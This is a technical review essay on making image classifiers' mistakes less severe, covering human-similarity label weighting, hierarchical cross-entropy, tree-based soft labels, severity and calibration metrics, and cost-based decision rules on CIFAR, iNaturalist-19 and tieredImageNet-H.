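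Fine-tuning probably also explains why the WordNet weights lowered accuracy by almost 6 points on CIFAR-10 but not at all on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 network started from a good solution and stayed close to it. In the 2020 version, the original and fine-tuned networks gave the same wrong label to 69% of the images that both got wrong.

### The averaged labels are a poor stand-in for CIFAR-10H

Olmo and colleagues use the network trained on averaged labels as a baseline to represent the method of Peterson and colleagues, who created CIFAR-10H, and conclude that both of their own methods are more accurate. But Peterson and colleagues trained on a separate target for each image, and their accuracy rose slightly, so the 8-point loss with averaged labels is not evidence about their method.

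It may not even be good evidence about averaging. When Peterson and colleagues used class averages in the last stage of training, VGG's cross-entropy against the ordinary labels was 0.22, compared with 0.20 when the last stage used ordinary labels. DenseNet's was 0.18, compared with 0.14. These differences are small, although they are in loss rather than accuracy, and the training started from a better point.

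The reported losses suggest another problem, which is that normalising the weights probably made them much flatter than the raw averages. A flatter target leaves a smaller margin for the correct class. People agree on most CIFAR-10 images, so the average label for a class should put nearly all its weight on the correct answer. If that weight were 95%, with the rest spread evenly, the lowest possible loss would be about 0.31. The network that Olmo and colleagues trained on averaged labels only got down to 2.26. Their standard network scored 14.76 on the same loss, which is also far too high for a target so close to an ordinary label.

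### Why the loss is a bad measure of surprise

The 2020 version of the paper uses the weighted loss on the test set as its measure of explicability, with lower values counting as better. The revision repeats these figures in an appendix, with small changes:

| Network trained with | Loss with averaged-label weights | Loss with survey weights | Loss with WordNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary labels | 14.76 | 5.04 | 16.04 |
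| averaged human labels | 2.25 | 1.88 | 2.31 |
| survey weights | 3.05 | 1.30 | 3.27 |
| WordNet weights | 2.35 | 1.56 | 2.46 |

The standard network is worst in every column, and Olmo and colleagues concluded in 2020 that ordinary training fails to capture what people expect of a classifier's mistakes. The network's confidence could also explain the result. Ordinary training produces very confident networks, with probabilities near zero for all labels but one, and this loss heavily penalises near-zero probabilities even when the top label is correct, as it was 92% of the time for this network.

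A program that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, whatever the picture, would have a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ in all three columns, if the weights in each row add up to 1. By this measure it would be far more explicable than the standard network. It would also beat the survey-trained network in two columns, and the WordNet-trained network on the loss that network was trained to minimise.

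The results on unfamiliar images are just as odd. The revision tests the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10+, a set of out-of-distribution images. The standard network's loss with averaged-label weights fell from 14.76 on the ordinary test set to 8.25 on CIFAR-10+, and with WordNet weights it fell from 16.04 to 8.71. The network probably just made less confident predictions on CIFAR-10+, since its mistakes there are very unlikely to have been more reasonable than on the ordinary test set.

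In the revision, Olmo and colleagues reject the measure themselves. When they compared each network on its own loss, the survey-trained one did best on CIFAR-10+, but human raters gave it the lowest rating of the three networks trained with similarity weights. They also criticise Peterson and colleagues for relying on loss values, which is partly fair, since confidence affects those results too. But when people are certain about an image, its human label is mostly close to certain, so a program that always gives each class 10% does badly on these labels.

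### Comparing the labels themselves

The 2020 version includes a more direct test, which compares the wrong labels that the standard and fine-tuned VGG networks gave to the CIFAR-100 images they both misclassified. By WordNet similarity, the fine-tuned network's label was closer to the truth for 18.3% of these images and further away for 12.6%. Both networks gave the same label for the remaining 69%. When their labels differed, the fine-tuned network's was closer about 59% of the time.

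That is an improvement, but a modest one for a method that cut the weighted loss from 16.4 to 5.7. The soft score in the revision also suggests a modest improvement. It too covers only shared mistakes, and with two networks, the two soft scores add up to the number of those mistakes. On CIFAR-100, there were 2,776 shared mistakes, and the gain from the WordNet weights was 30, or about 1%.

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, all four networks misclassified 298 images, and the standard network's wrong labels for these images scored best. The sample is small, and images that four networks all get wrong are probably unusual. Still, this is the only test that compared all three sources of similarity on familiar images, and none of them improved on ordinary training.

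Comparing only shared mistakes means that every network is judged on the same images. But it also hides any damage the new training does, because new mistakes don't affect the score, however absurd they are. The WordNet-trained network made 1,397 mistakes on CIFAR-10, and the comparison leaves out 1,099 of them, including every image that the standard network got right and the WordNet-trained one got wrong.

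The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because it scores wrong labels using the same class similarities that were used in training. A network trained to favour labels that are close in WordNet should score well on WordNet similarity, whether or not that similarity matches people's judgements. Training with WordNet weights and scoring the top labels with the survey could reduce the problem.

The paper's examples show the method's promise and a problem with scoring by class names. The standard CIFAR-100 network classified flowers as crabs and plates, and a girl as a dolphin. The fine-tuned network gave closer labels in such cases. Another image, labelled "television", shows a person on a television screen. The standard network classified it as "snake" and the fine-tuned one as "boy". Most people would find "boy" reasonable, but a score based on class names treats it as a confusion between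 a child and an appliance.

Olmo and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map over the picture, to see which parts of an image influenced the answer. In one ImageNet example, both networks classified a garter snake as a sea snake, but the standard network's answer depended more on the background and the WordNet-trained network's more on the animal. In another, the WordNet-trained network classified an envelope as a binder, while the standard one classified it as a laptop. The paper shows 15 such images and doesn't measure the effect over a whole test set.

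### The human ratings

The strongest evidence for the method is a survey in which people rated the networks' mistakes from 0 to 4, with higher ratings for more reasonable mistakes, because these ratings don't depend on the similarity tables. On ImageNet, the average rating was 1.456 for the standard network and 2.897 for the one trained with WordNet weights, which is above the scale's midpoint of 2. On CIFAR-10+, the standard network averaged 0.741 and the other three about 1.7 to 1.8, all below the midpoint.

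These are large differences, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point. However, the researchers chose the rated images for their egregious mistakes, so the averages don't describe typical mistakes. Choosing images this way can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose two equally good networks each give an absurd label to one in ten of the images they get wrong, independently. If someone picks the images to which the first network gave absurd labels, the second will give absurd labels to only a tenth of them and will look far better. Picking images by the second network's worst mistakes would reverse the result. A random sample of each network's mistakes, rated by people who don't know which network made them, would avoid the problem.

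The CIFAR-10+ ratings also cast doubt on whether the details of human similarity were responsible for the improvement. If they were, the source of the weights should matter more. The three tables of weights are quite different, and the networks trained on them differ by more than 7 points in accuracy on CIFAR-10, yet their ratings are within about 0.1 of one another. Perhaps any soft target helps on unfamiliar images. Label smoothing would have been the obvious control, but none of the four CIFAR-10 networks used it.

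Other kinds of robustness improved too, but mostly in a range where it hardly matters. On the poster, Olmo and colleagues give the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy on images with random noise and on images altered by the fast gradient sign method:

| Network trained with | Accuracy with random noise | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary labels | 17.03% | 9.98% |
| averaged human labels | 17.08% | 12.14% |
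| survey weights | 21.45% | 11.73% |
| WordNet weights | 28.76% | 12.63% |

Random guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10%, so none of the networks withstood the attack. On noisy images, the WordNet-trained network was almost 12 points more accurate than the standard one, although it was 6 points less accurate on clean images.

### Asking people about severity instead of surprise

Olmo and colleagues suggest that a practical system should combine weights for how surprising a mistake is, its operational cost and its effect on society. Researchers can survey people about any of these, and the answers may differ.

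*What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) reports a public survey on how serious different mistakes by a self-driving car would be. Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people answered 5,045 questions about street photographs. Each question highlighted one object and asked how serious it would be for the car's software to put it in each of five wrong categories. The scale ran from 1, as serious as mistaking a car for a bus, to 1,000,000, for a fatal mistake. The researchers randomly assigned participants to answer either as a passenger in the car or as someone else in traffic.

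On average, people in the role of another road user rated mistaking a human for drivable road about six times as severe as passengers did. Women rated it about eleven times as severe as men did. Chance alone would produce differences as large as those between the two perspectives about once in 200 times. None of a million random reshufflings of the data produced a difference between women and men as large as the real one. A single table of averages, like the one from Olmo and colleagues' 46 participants, may therefore hide real disagreement about which mistakes are bad.

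Chan and colleagues then used the costs to choose a label for each pixel of a street scene, without retraining the network. The standard measure of quality in this task is mean IoU, the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a category divided by their combined area, averaged over categories. Mean IoU fell from 90.0% to 81.6%. In return, the software correctly labelled 94.3% of human pixels, up from 91.8%, but the share of its "human" labels that were correct fell from 88.2% to 85.5%.

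Participants who answered as other road users set a higher penalty for overlooking a human than those who answered as passengers, yet their penalties led the software to find fewer human pixels (93.7% against 94.6%). This could happen because they also set a higher penalty for wrongly reporting a human, and only the relative sizes of the penalties affect the decision. Participants saw each confusion separately and could not know how their answers would combine. Chan and colleagues say they do not recommend using the surveyed penalties in real cars.

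## Building a class hierarchy into the loss: tieredImageNet-H and iNaturalist-19

A class hierarchy can be used to assign a distance to every pair of classes without surveying people, even for the 1,010 species in iNaturalist-19. Bertinetto and colleagues built two training losses on such distances, hierarchical cross-entropy and tree-based soft labels. Each loss has one adjustable number that controls how much the hierarchy matters, and at one end of that number's range the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

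Both losses lowered mean mistake severity, but the larger reductions also reduced top-1 accuracy by 6 to 12 points. At a weaker setting on iNaturalist-19, severity fell slightly and accuracy stayed the same. Later studies question whether lower mean severity means better mistakes, and one reports an ordinary network that is five points more accurate than the network trained at the weaker setting.

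### Hierarchical cross-entropy

A network that gives every label a probability also implies one for every broader category, namely the sum over the labels inside it. One can therefore write a label's probability as a chain of choices on the way down from the root of the tree. In the small tree used earlier to explain LCA height,

$$p(\text{dog}) = p(\text{animal}) \times p(\text{canine} \mid \text{animal}) \times p(\text{dog} \mid \text{canine})$$

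Suppose the network gives a picture of a dog probabilities of 0.6 for dog, 0.2 for wolf, 0.1 for lion and 0.1 for airplane. The animals total 0.9 and the canines 0.8, so the three factors are 0.9, 0.889 (0.8/0.9) and 0.75 (0.6/0.8), and their product is 0.6. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the ordinary cross-entropy of 0.511 consists of 0.105 for choosing between animals and vehicles, 0.118 for choosing between canines and felines, and 0.288 for choosing between dog and wolf.

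Hierarchical cross-entropy (HXE) gives these terms different weights. Let $C^{(0)}$ be the true label, $C^{(1)}$ its parent, and so on up to the root $C^{(n)}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HXE}} = -\sum_{l=0}^{n-1} e^{-\alpha h(C^{(l)})} \ln p\left(C^{(l)} \mid C^{(l+1)}\right)$$

where $h$ counts steps down from the root, so that "animal" has $h = 1$ and "dog" has $h = 3$. Choices near the root get the largest weights. If the network gives "dog" 0.6 and puts the other 0.4 on a single wrong label, the losses are:

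| Label with the other 0.4 | Cross-entropy | HXE with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| wolf | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| lion | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| airplane | 0.51 | 0.31 |

With α = 0, all the weights are 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Raising α penalizes distant confusions more heavily relative to close ones, by a factor of $e^\alpha$ for each level. The effect is much stronger on a tall tree. The tieredImageNet-H tree has 843 nodes and up to 12 steps from root to label, according to *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025). The height of 13 that Bertinetto and colleagues give seems to count the root as well. On the longest path, the first choice weighs about three times as much as the last when α is 0.1, and about 245 times when α is 0.5.

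A network can still bring this loss to zero by giving the correct label a probability of 1, which isn't true of the weighted loss that Olmo and colleagues used. Even for ambiguous pictures, the ideal probabilities are the same as under ordinary cross-entropy, because all the branches at a given fork in the hierarchy have the same weight. A network with unlimited capacity and data would therefore learn the same probabilities for any value of α. Real networks have limited capacity and data, so α affects which distinctions they learn well.

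In *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, Garg, Sani and Anand (2022) rewrite the loss as a weighted sum of ordinary cross-entropies, one for each level of the tree. With α = 0.5 in the small tree, the weights are 0.22 for naming the dog, 0.14 for recognising a canine and 0.24 for recognising an animal. They think the terms for coarse categories are probably why accuracy suffers, since earlier work had found that training on coarse categories makes networks worse at fine ones.

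### Tree-based soft labels

The second loss keeps the usual cross-entropy formula and changes the target. For an image of class $C$, the target for label $A$ is

$$y_A = \frac{e^{-\beta d(A,C)}}{\sum_B e^{-\beta d(B,C)}}$$

where $d$ is the LCA height of the two labels divided by the height of the tree. In the small tree, a wolf is at distance 1/3 from a dog, the two cats are at 2/3 and the four vehicles at 1. The target for a dog then depends on β as follows:

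| β | dog | wolf | both cats together | all vehicles together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 96.3% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 68% | 18% | 9% | 5% |

A very large β gives the ordinary label, and β = 0 spreads the target evenly over all classes. Every picture of a class shares one target, as in the study by Olmo and colleagues. The WordNet similarities in that study fall so slowly that most of the target can end up on wrong labels. The exponential solves this problem because one can choose β to make the target as sharp as desired.

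Bertinetto and colleagues suggest that these targets could represent the uncertainty of a person who has trouble telling related classes apart. They also suggest that the targets could specify how similarly the network should respond to related classes, much as a small network can learn from the full output of a larger one.

Under this formula, a network that matches its target gives the correct label a raw score exactly $\beta d$ higher than label $A$'s. The iNaturalist tree has seven steps from root to species, so the margin over another species in the same genus is 30/7, or 4.3, when β is 30. At β = 10 the margin is 1.4, and each sister species gets 24% as much weight as the true one. Small errors in the scores can then change the answer, mostly to another species in the same genus.

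### What the settings cost

Bertinetto and colleagues trained the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with each loss. They tried α from 0.1 to 0.9 and β from 4 to 30, then picked a gentle and a strong setting of each loss to evaluate on the test images.

| Dataset | Loss | Top-1 error | Mean severity | Distance at 1 | Distance at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tieredImageNet-H | cross-entropy | 31.58% | 6.97 | 2.20 | 5.63 |
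| | HXE, α = 0.2 | 32.31% | 6.87 | 2.22 | 5.53 |
| | HXE, α = 0.5 | 37.24% | 6.58 | 2.45 | 5.44 |
| | soft labels, β = 30 | 31.72% | 6.98 | 2.21 | 5.62 |
| | soft labels, β = 5 | 37.29% | 6.62 | 2.47 | 5.19 |
| iNaturalist-19 | cross-entropy | 44.04% | 2.43 | 1.07 | 1.91 |
| | HXE, α = 0.1 | 44.01% | 2.33 | 1.03 | 1.79 |
| | HXE, α = 0.5 | 52.06% | 2.16 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| | soft labels, β = 30 | 44.00% | 2.35 | 1.03 | 1.58 |
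| | soft labels, β = 10 | 55.54% | 2.10 | 1.16 | 1.48 |

On tieredImageNet-H, α = 0.5 lowers the mean severity of mistakes from 6.97 to 6.58 but raises top-1 error by 5.66 points, from 31.58% to 37.24%. The strong settings raise error even more on iNaturalist-19, where β = 10 adds more than 11 points.

On iNaturalist-19, the gentle settings seem to make mistakes less severe without reducing accuracy. With β = 30, severity falls from 2.43 to 2.35 and error barely changes, from 44.04% to 44.00%. The runners-up improve more than the top answer, with distance at 5 falling from 1.91 to 1.58, which would help someone who looks at a short list of candidates. On tieredImageNet-H, the same β has no measurable effect.

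These were still better compromises than earlier methods offered. Barz and Denzler's method, which places labels on a sphere so that related ones lie close together, had a severity of 6.69 and an error of 41.53% on tieredImageNet-H. HXE with α = 0.5 had lower severity and lower error. Bertinetto and colleagues conclude that top-1 accuracy and the hierarchical measures are inherently in tension, and speculate that this may be related to the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to adversarial attacks.

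The paper's margins of error are very narrow, but they come from five neighbouring checkpoints of a training run, so they leave out the variation between separate runs. The tieredImageNet-H error rates are also probably too low. The dataset has 750 images per class, far more than ImageNet's validation and test sets could supply, so most of its images must come from ImageNet's training set. The network had therefore probably seen many of the test images before the experiment. This affects the comparison between losses less, because training started from the same weights for each loss.

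### Training on a random tree

Things that are close together in WordNet or the biological taxonomy often look alike. Bertinetto and colleagues tested how much this matters by randomising the nodes of the tree and training networks with the randomised tree. The networks did much worse on the hierarchical measures, which were now based on the random tree. A network evidently can't learn to mistake dogs for airplanes rather than wolves just because a tree puts dogs and airplanes together.

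This limits what a custom hierarchy can do. For a self-driving car, an engineer might want a tree that groups objects by how the car should react to them. If objects in the same group look nothing alike, the loss may have little effect on which objects the network confuses.

For several values of α and β, top-1 error was lower with the random tree than with the real one. Bertinetto and colleagues speculate that a tree tied to appearance stops the network from exploiting brittle correlations that happen to raise accuracy. A simpler possible explanation is that, with the real tree, the loss requires the smallest margins between the species that are hardest to tell apart. A random tree usually puts lookalikes on distant branches, so the loss pushes hard to separate them.

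Karthik and colleagues shuffled the classes among the leaves of the tree and came to a different view. They argue that a misleading tree can stop a network from learning robust features and cause more mistakes, and say their experiments support this. Both groups present their results only as plots, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree.

### Better mistakes or just more mild ones?

Karthik and colleagues mainly object to mean severity because it falls whenever a classifier makes additional mistakes that are milder than its existing average. A classifier that makes 20 mistakes on 100 images, ten severe ones with height 3 and ten mild ones with height 1, has a mean severity of 40/20, or 2.0. If it gets ten more of the images wrong, all mildly, the mean drops to 50/30, or 1.67, even though the classifier is worse and still makes every severe mistake.

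They argue that the two losses lowered the average severity of mistakes largely by adding mild ones. They retrained the networks and counted the mistakes at each height for HXE with α = 0.6 and soft labels with β = 4. Both made about as many severe mistakes as cross-entropy, but more mild ones. On distance at 1, none of the earlier methods was significantly better than cross-entropy. *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification* (2023) gives the same explanation for the lower severity of HXE with α = 0.6.

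Bertinetto and colleagues' averages partly fit this account. On tieredImageNet-H, α = 0.5 adds 566 mistakes per 10,000 images and raises the total height of all mistakes from about 22,000 to 24,500. This increase would be consistent with every old mistake remaining and the new ones having an average height of 4.4. On iNaturalist-19, the same setting adds about 800 mistakes but raises the total by only about 540. Every mistake has a height of at least 1, so some of the old ones must have become milder or disappeared.

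Garg and colleagues reply that distance at 1 has the opposite bias. It includes a zero for every correct answer, so it mostly tracks accuracy. In the example above, the first classifier has a distance at 1 of 0.40. A classifier that makes only 12 mistakes, all severe, scores 0.36 and looks better, although the first classifier makes only 10 severe mistakes. Bertinetto and colleagues had already found that distance at 1 and top-1 error lay almost on a straight line when plotted together. Garg and colleagues conclude that a method should lower severity without raising the number of mistakes, and they report both the number of mistakes and their total height.

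Counting the worst mistakes directly avoids both problems. Garg and colleagues report how often each network's label falls in the right group at every level of the tree. The share of images for which even the broadest group is wrong follows from their figures:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | HXE, α = 0.6 | Soft labels, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.88% | 3.53% | 3.81% |
| iNaturalist-19 | 2.48% | 2.19% | 2.11% |
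| tieredImageNet-H | 1.93% | 1.68% | 1.99% |

HXE prevented some of the worst mistakes on the two larger datasets, but it made many more mistakes overall. Per 10,000 images, it made 25 fewer of the worst mistakes and 390 more mistakes overall on tieredImageNet-H, and 29 fewer of the worst and about 900 more overall on iNaturalist-19. On CIFAR-100, both losses made the worst mistakes more common.

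*Hier-COS* (2025) repeats both objections and adds a third, that distance at k ignores the order of the k labels. For a picture of a dog, a classifier that ranks the labels dog, wolf, lion gets the same distance at 3 as one that ranks them lion, wolf, dog. The paper proposes a new measure based on a preferred ordering of the classes.

### Damage to calibration

Karthik and colleagues also checked whether the networks' confidence matched their accuracy. They grouped predictions by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. They measured this error before and after temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all raw scores by one number chosen on validation images.

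| Loss | tieredImageNet-H, before → after scaling | iNaturalist-19, before → after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 1.6% → 1.6% | 4.3% → 1.4% |
| label smoothing | 9.6% → 2.3% | 4.9% → 1.1% |
| HXE, α = 0.2 | 1.5% → 1.5% | 4.4% → 1.5% |
| HXE, α = 0.6 | 6.3% → 3.3% | 5.2% → 5.2% |
| soft labels, β = 15 | 7.1% → 4.8% | 34.6% → 16.6% |
| soft labels, β = 4 | 57.2% → 11.1% | 19.3% → 11.5% |

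Karthik and colleagues describe both losses as badly calibrated, but soft labels harm calibration far more. HXE is minimized by the same probabilities as cross-entropy, so it doesn't reward confidence that is too high or too low. With α = 0.4 on iNaturalist-19, its calibration error was 1.1%, lower than cross-entropy's.

Soft labels with a low β make poor calibration almost unavoidable. With β = 4, even the most distant label gets $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, of the true label's weight, and tieredImageNet-H has 607 wrong labels, so the true label's share of the target can't exceed about 8%. A network that learned these targets perfectly would therefore never be more than about 8% confident, yet Garg and colleagues found that a network trained on them is right about 61% of the time. This implies a gap of about 53 points between confidence and accuracy, close to the 57 in the table.

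On iNaturalist-19 the network's confidence is even lower, but with β = 4 it is right only about a quarter of the time, so its confidence can't fall as far below its accuracy. The lower figure there therefore isn't evidence of better calibration.

Temperature scaling removes much, but not all, of the error. Someone who uses the probabilities to decide when to double-check an answer would still be worse off than with ordinary training, even if the wrong answers looked more reasonable.

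### Comparison with better-trained networks

The free gain on iNaturalist-19 depended on a weak baseline. Karthik and colleagues skipped a step that shrank the images in advance, and ordinary cross-entropy then reached 59.62% accuracy, compared with 58.19% for soft labels with β = 30. Garg and colleagues went further and looked for the best training settings for each method, averaging three runs:

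| Loss | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 severity | iNaturalist-19 error | iNaturalist-19 severity | tieredImageNet-H error | tieredImageNet-H severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 22.27% | 2.35 | 36.44% | 2.39 | 30.60% | 7.05 |
| HXE, α = 0.1 | 28.41% | 2.43 | 41.48% | 2.41 | 30.72% | 7.00 |
| HXE, α = 0.6 | 30.42% | 2.29 | 45.45% | 2.24 | 34.50% | 6.73 |
| soft labels, β = 30 | 26.99% | 2.38 | 41.67% | 2.32 | 30.53% | 7.05 |
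| soft labels, β = 4 | 32.15% | 2.21 | 74.70% | 1.82 | 38.99% | 6.60 |

On iNaturalist-19, soft labels with β = 30 now have an error of 41.67%, against 36.44% for cross-entropy. Their mistakes are still slightly milder, but there are so many more of them that distance at 1 is worse (0.97 against 0.87). For β = 4, *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) reports an error of 32.58% and a severity of 2.21, almost the same as the figures in the CIFAR-100 column.

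The five-point gap is probably due more to the optimiser than to the loss. On CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist-19, Garg and colleagues trained cross-entropy with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for a whole group of weights. They trained HXE and soft labels with Adam, which adapts the step for each weight, because they found it worked best for these two losses. When Bertinetto and colleagues used Adam for everything, HXE with α = 0.1 had the same error on iNaturalist-19 as cross-entropy.

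With a large enough β, soft labels are the same as ordinary labels and should give the same accuracy. On the CIFAR-100 tree, β = 30 still puts about 99% of the target on the correct class, yet error was almost five points higher than with cross-entropy. Such a small change in the target is very unlikely to raise error that much. Karthik and colleagues tried β = 200 on iNaturalist-19, where a sister species gets less than a trillionth of the true species' weight. Accuracy was still 0.9 points below cross-entropy, so differences of about a point between their networks may mean little.

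Soft labels and HXE were still less accurate than cross-entropy with a stronger network. In *Bidirectional Logits Tree*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on iNaturalist-19 five times with each loss. Accuracy was 70.66% with cross-entropy, 68.47% with soft labels and 67.16% with HXE. Soft labels lowered severity from 2.29 to 2.19, while HXE left it at 2.29. But they also used different optimizers, SGD for cross-entropy and Adam for the other two losses.

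The newest comparison, by Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026), in *When Labels Have Structure*, uses NABirds, a dataset of 555 bird categories. They trained several networks from scratch under what they describe as identical conditions:

| Loss | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-34 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 62.94% | 71.01% | 59.07% |
| label smoothing | 66.57% | 72.15% | 71.47% |
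| soft labels, β = 10 | 67.04% | 71.01% | 70.41% |
| soft labels, β = 30 | 59.21% | 62.36% | 59.98% |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | 65.98% | 70.62% | 69.57% |

Here the tree-based losses sometimes raise accuracy a lot, but ordinary label smoothing does about as well without a tree. The results are also erratic. On this tree, the target for β = 30 hardly differs from an ordinary label, yet ResNet-34's accuracy was almost nine points lower with it than with cross-entropy.

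When the researchers instead trained only a final layer on top of a fixed, pretrained network, using β = 30 matched cross-entropy's accuracy of 83.50% on NABirds. HXE reached 79.09% with α = 0.2 and 64.86% with α = 0.5. Its weights are all below 1, so it may have learned too slowly. The paper gives no severity figures for any of these networks.

Garg and colleagues' comparison on tieredImageNet-H is probably the fairest test of both accuracy and severity, since it used Adam with the same step size for every loss. HXE with α = 0.1 lowered severity from 7.05 to 7.00 and raised error by 0.12 points. With α = 0.6, it lowered severity to 6.73 and raised error by 3.9 points.

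## Changing the decision rule and leaving the network alone

Hierarchical losses change what a network learns. It takes less computation to keep an ordinarily trained network and change only the last step, where the program turns probabilities into a label. Under conditional risk minimisation, the program outputs the label with the lowest expected penalty instead of the most probable one. The penalty for a wrong label increases with its distance from the correct label.

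Karthik and colleagues revived this rule for deep networks, using LCA height as the penalty for each mistake. On CIFAR-100, iNaturalist-19 and tieredImageNet-H, it changed top-1 error by less than 0.1 points. Mistakes became only slightly milder, but the runners-up were much closer to the correct label in the tree.

### The expected cost of an answer

For each candidate label $k$, the program computes

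$$R(k) = \sum_j C_{kj}\, p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the network's probability for label $j$ and $C_{kj}$ is the cost of answering $k$ when the truth is $j$. It then outputs the label with the smallest $R$.

Karthik and colleagues illustrate the rule with two flowers and two vehicles. Suppose that confusing two labels from the same group costs 1, that confusing a flower with a vehicle costs 2, and that the network gives a picture these probabilities:

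| Answer | Probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.40 | 0.02 × 1 + 0.58 × 2 = 1.18 |
| tulip | 0.02 | 0.40 × 1 + 0.58 × 2 = 1.56 |
| bus | 0.30 | 0.28 × 1 + 0.42 × 2 = 1.12 |
| car | 0.28 | 0.30 × 1 + 0.42 × 2 = 1.14 |

"Rose" is the most probable label, but the picture more likely shows a vehicle than a flower, so the rule selects "bus". This lowers the chance of being right from 0.40 to 0.30, but it also lowers the chance of confusing a flower with a vehicle from 0.58 to 0.42.

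The rule needs no retraining and has no setting to tune. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* timed it at about 0.03 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for picking the most probable label. The rule also leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, so it avoids the damage to calibration that tree-based soft labels cause.

The idea is much older than deep networks. *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification* traces it to a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart. Deng and colleagues applied it to ImageNet in 2010 with penalties based on WordNet, so that calling a dog a cat carried a smaller penalty than calling it a microwave. Their classifiers didn't output probabilities, so Deng and colleagues estimated them by fitting a curve to the raw scores or by counting how many of the most similar training images belonged to each class, according to Karthik and colleagues.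 Deng and colleagues reported more informative answers, but their most accurate ordinary classifier named the right category for only 6.4% of images when choosing among 10,184 categories. Karthik and colleagues think the method wasn't useful in practice then because modern machine-learning tools didn't exist yet.

### When a trade-off is unavoidable

Suppose the network's probabilities are exact, so that of all the pictures that get the probabilities in the table, 40% show roses and 30% show buses. Answering "rose" for these pictures is then right 40% of the time, and any other answer is right less often. The same reasoning works for any set of probabilities, so no rule can get a higher top-1 accuracy out of this network than picking the most probable label. Answering $k$ instead lowers the chance of being right by $p_{\max} - p_k$, which is 10 points for "bus".

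If the probabilities are exact, choosing the label with the lowest expected cost is the best rule for hierarchical distance at 1, which is the average cost over all images. This rule necessarily loses some accuracy, but only on images where the label it chooses isn't also the most probable one. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* points out that researchers often choose the most probable label even when they score a model on measures for which another rule would be better.

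The rule doesn't directly minimise mean mistake severity. In the example, severity falls from 1.97 (1.18/0.60) to 1.60 (1.12/0.70), mostly because "bus" is wrong more often. The dispute over severity measures arises from this effect.

A method can therefore make mistakes milder without losing accuracy only if it has better probabilities, which can mean more informative as well as more exact. A network that sees only blurred pictures could have exact probabilities, and a network that sees the sharp originals could still beat it on both accuracy and severity. Training on many people's labels can help in this way, because the labels contain additional information about each image. A decision rule adds no such information, so it can raise accuracy only where the network's probabilities are wrong and the rule's penalties for different mistakes happen to push the answer toward the correct class.

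### Why confident mistakes survive

Karthik and colleagues prove that the rule never replaces a label whose probability is above 0.5, whatever the shape of the tree. To see why, let $i$ be that label and $j$ any other, and let $h$ be the height of the smallest category that contains both.

Labels outside this category are equally far from $i$ and $j$, so they add the same amount to both expected costs. Inside the category, answering $j$ costs at least $h\,p_i$, because the truth is $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the two labels are $h$ apart. Answering $i$ costs at most $h(1 - p_i)$, because no two labels in the category are more than $h$ apart and the others have a total probability of at most $1 - p_i$. Subtracting gives

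$$R(j) - R(i) \;\ge\; h\,p_i - h(1 - p_i) \;=\; h(2p_i - 1)$$

which is positive whenever $p_i > 0.5$.

The proof also works under a weaker condition. The rule ranks label $i$ above $j$ whenever $i$ has more than half of the probability inside their smallest shared category. In the example, the rule can therefore replace "rose" with a vehicle but never with "tulip". More generally, labels directly under the same parent keep their order of probability, since they are all the same distance from any other label. On iNaturalist-19, the rule therefore never replaces the most probable species with another from the same genus, and it switches to a different genus only when the change is worth the loss in probability.

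The rule can't correct an absurd mistake when the network is confident in it. If a network gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.95 for "airplane", the answer remains "airplane". Such mistakes are arguably the ones that surprise people most. Karthik and colleagues note that deep networks tend to be overconfident and that the top probability is above 0.5 for a significant number of test images. The rule can therefore help only where the network is unsure, and a user who sees the probabilities could treat those answers with caution anyway.

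The guarantee depends on penalties that behave like distances in a tree, and penalties based on real harm may not behave this way. Suppose the penalty is 20 for calling a melanoma a harmless mole and 1 for the opposite mistake. If the network gives "mole" a probability of 0.90 and "melanoma" 0.10, the expected penalty is 2.0 for answering "mole" and 0.9 for answering "melanoma", so the rule chooses "melanoma" even though "mole" has a probability of 90%. With only these two labels and penalties, the rule amounts to answering "melanoma" whenever its probability is above 1/21, or about 5%.

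Costs like these can lower performance much more, as the surveyed penalties did in the street-scene study by Chan, Dardashti and colleagues.

### Results on three datasets

Garg and colleagues tested ordinary cross-entropy networks with both rules and averaged three training runs. In each cell, the first figure is for the most probable label and the second for the lowest expected cost:

| Dataset | Top-1 error | Mean severity | Distance at 1 | Distance at 5 | Distance at 20 |
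|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 22.27% → 22.23% | 2.35 → 2.31 | 0.52 → 0.51 | 2.24 → 1.11 | 3.17 → 2.18 |
| iNaturalist-19 | 36.44% → 36.51% | 2.39 → 2.33 | 0.87 → 0.85 | 1.97 → 1.32 | 3.25 → 1.86 |
| tieredImageNet-H | 30.60% → 30.67% | 7.05 → 6.99 | 2.16 → 2.14 | 5.67 → 4.95 | 7.17 → 6.11 |

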